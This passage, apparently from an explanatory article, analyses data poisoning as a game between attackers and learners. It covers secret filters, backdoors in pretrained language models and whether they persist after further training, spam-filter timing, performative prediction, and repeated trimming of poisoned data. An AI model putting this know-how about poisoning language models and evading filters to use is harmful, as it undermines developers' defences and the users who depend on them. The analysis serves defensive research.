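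An attacker who doesn't know the filter can't calculate this number. It can post many more documents than it expects to need, but that may make the poison easier to notice. Some types of poison are also harder to filter than others. A filter could presumably find long runs of random tokens easily, but the poison that Draganov and colleagues built in 2026 survived 11 defences that acted on the data. If the developer keeps its filter secret and can't recognise the poison, neither side sees the other's choice, so they effectively choose the filter and the attack at the same time.

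The effects of later training stages are also hard to predict. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they did not insert theirs during pretraining. The 250 documents are thus enough to affect the pretrained model, but the public will use a version that has been trained further.

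### The slower player leads

When both sides keep adapting, asking who moved first isn't useful. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that who leads depends on how often each side updates. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week. By the time the spammers see how a week's messages performed, the provider has adjusted the filter to them. A sensible spammer therefore anticipates the retrained filter when choosing messages, which makes the spammer the leader. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammers have time to find the best way past it, and the provider leads.

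Brückner and Scheffer objected to treating the adversary as the leader because the adversary would have to reveal its future data in advance. A fast learner can learn from the first messages of the week before most of them arrive, so it doesn't need advance notice.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that the faster player's updates approach a best response between the slower player's moves, so play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower player leads. The proof assumes that one player updates much faster than the other, that each has a unique best response, and that the slower player learns well from experience. In their simulations, the faster player made 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower player. When both sides adapt at about the same pace, the theorem doesn't determine who leads.

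Their regression example shows that both sides can prefer the same order. In its simplest version, a bank predicts an outcome from one feature, which has mean 0 and variance 1 among honest applicants. The true outcome is the feature plus some noise. The bank predicts $w$ times the feature, and every applicant can raise the feature by the same amount $\mu$, up to a limit of 2. The applicants gain $\mu w$ on average, and the bank's loss, leaving out the noise, is

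$$\tfrac12\big[(1-w)^2 + \mu^2w^2\big].$$

The bank's best response to a given $\mu$ is $w = 1/(1+\mu^2)$, and the applicants' best response to any positive $w$ is $\mu = 2$.

| Who leads | Applicants' change $\mu$ | Bank's weight $w$ | Applicants' gain | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Applicants who lead know that a larger change to the feature would make the bank rely on it less, so they make a smaller change, and both sides do better.

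The example depends on the model having no constant term. If the bank could subtract a constant from every prediction, it would cancel the shared change, and the order wouldn't matter. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that, for logistic regression, both sides do at least as well when the applicants lead. Only applicants with the unfavourable label change their features in that case, so a constant can't simply cancel the change. In simulations, this order had a clear advantage in some settings and none in others.

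The argument about speed also applies to poisoning, but a learner can update different parts of its pipeline at different speeds. Suppose it retrains every week and keeps the same filter for a year, while the attacker changes its poison every month. The attacker is then the leader with respect to the model's parameters and the follower with respect to the filter.

### Retraining without looking ahead

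A learner that reacts to each new batch of data may settle on a worse model than one that anticipates how the data will change. Research on performative prediction studies models whose use changes the data they later face. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of solution. If $D(w)$ is the data that appears after the learner deploys model $w$, they are

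$$w_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_w \text{Risk}\big(w,\, D(w_{\text{stable}})\big), \qquad w_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\min_w \text{Risk}\big(w,\, D(w)\big).$$

A stable model is the best one for the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data doesn't change it. An optimal model has the lowest loss after the data change in response to its deployment, which is what a Stackelberg leader wants.

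The bank example can show the difference if we replace the limit on $\mu$ with a cost of $\mu^2/2$, which makes the applicants' best response $\mu = w$. A bank that starts at $w = 1$ and retrains after each reaction moves to 0.5, then 0.8, and settles near 0.68, with a loss of 0.159. A bank that anticipates the applicants' reaction chooses about 0.59, with a loss of 0.145.

In the basic version of performative prediction, the data distribution depends only on the currently deployed model. This assumption fits poorly when the learner keeps old data, because poisoned examples from last year stay in the archive after the attacker has changed its method.

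### When cooperation depends on another round

Repeating the game can also change the players' incentives. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a collector who gathers data in rounds and trims values above a threshold. The attacker knows the previous round's threshold. In a single round, the two sides choose simultaneously. The numbers in the table below are invented but satisfy the paper's conditions. Each cell gives the collector's loss, then the attacker's gain.

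| | Mild poison | Harsh poison |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient trimming | 3, 2 | 13, 12 |
| Strict trimming | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |

If the collector trims leniently, the attacker does best with harsh poison, to which the collector's best response is strict trimming. The only stable pair of fixed choices is strict trimming with harsh poison, although both sides would prefer lenient trimming with mild poison. If the attacker moved first and the collector could see its choice, the attacker would pick mild poison, because the collector would then trim leniently and the attacker would gain 2 instead of 0.

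Over many rounds, the threat of strict trimming can have the same effect. Suppose an attacker who cheats gains $g$ per round, while one who holds back gains $g - \delta$. The collector misses a cheat with probability $p$, and otherwise trims so strictly from then on that the attacker gains nothing more. If each round is worth $d$ times as much to the attacker as the one before, holding back is worth $(g-\delta)/(1-d)$ in total and cheating is worth $g/(1-dp)$. The attacker therefore holds back if

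$$\delta < \frac{d(1-p)}{1-dp}\,g.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$, the attacker will give up to 82% of $g$ per round to keep the collector lenient. If the collector misses 95% of cheats, this falls to 31%. With only one round, $d$ is zero and the attacker always cheats. A one-shot model would therefore predict harsh poison even where mild poison might last for years.

Fu and colleagues call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. The name makes sense if the collector leads by committing to a policy for all rounds, but not if it chooses one threshold at a time. They call this policy Tit-for-tat, but unlike the usual strategy of that name, it never forgives an opponent who stops cheating. When data are noisy, a bad round will eventually trigger the punishment even if nobody cheated, so they propose a second policy, Elastic, which adjusts the threshold a little each round.

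The experiments are less convincing than the formula. As printed, the Elastic rule raises the threshold after more extreme poison, which makes trimming more lenient when it should be stricter. The attacker in these tests also follows a preset rule instead of looking for its best response. On a data set of 600 examples with an attack ratio of 0.4, an SVM reached 95.5% accuracy without trimming and 96.1% with Tit-for-tat, a difference of fewer than four examples if accuracy was measured on all 600.

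### Matching the game to the pipeline

A one-shot game with the attacker as leader reasonably describes a learner that downloads a fixed data set, trains once by a method the attacker can guess, and never deals with that attacker again. The game overstates the attacker's power if the learner can keep the data and try other methods later, and can understate it if the attacker sees each newly trained model before choosing more poison. It also leaves out any reason a player might have to hold back for the sake of future rounds.

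| Pipeline | Who commits first | What the other side sees | Game that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of picture addresses, no hash checks | The curator, then the attacker | The attacker sees the list; the learner sees the pictures but not which ones changed | Three moves, with the attacker leading the learner |
| The same list with hash checks | An attacker who controls a page before the curator visits | The curator sees the page but can't tell that it is poison | Attacker-led, but without the list to guide the attacker |
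| Wikipedia snapshots | The curator, through its timetable | The attacker sees the timetable; the learner sees only the snapshot | The attacker follows the curator and leads the learner |
| Photos altered for protection | The photo's owner | The company sees the photos and can usually run the same tool | Owner-led, with a learner who can change methods later |
| Web text for a language model | The attacker | The developer sees the documents but may not recognise the poison; the attacker may not know the filter | Attacker-led for the parameters, simultaneous for a secret filter |
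| Spam filter retrained every few hours | Spammers who adapt weekly | The provider sees the new messages as they arrive | Attacker-led |
| Spam filter left in place for months | The provider | Spammers see which messages get through | Learner-led, as in the SPG |
| Data collected and trimmed in rounds | The collector, if it can commit to a policy | The attacker sees the last threshold; the collector sees the quality of the last batch | Repeated game |
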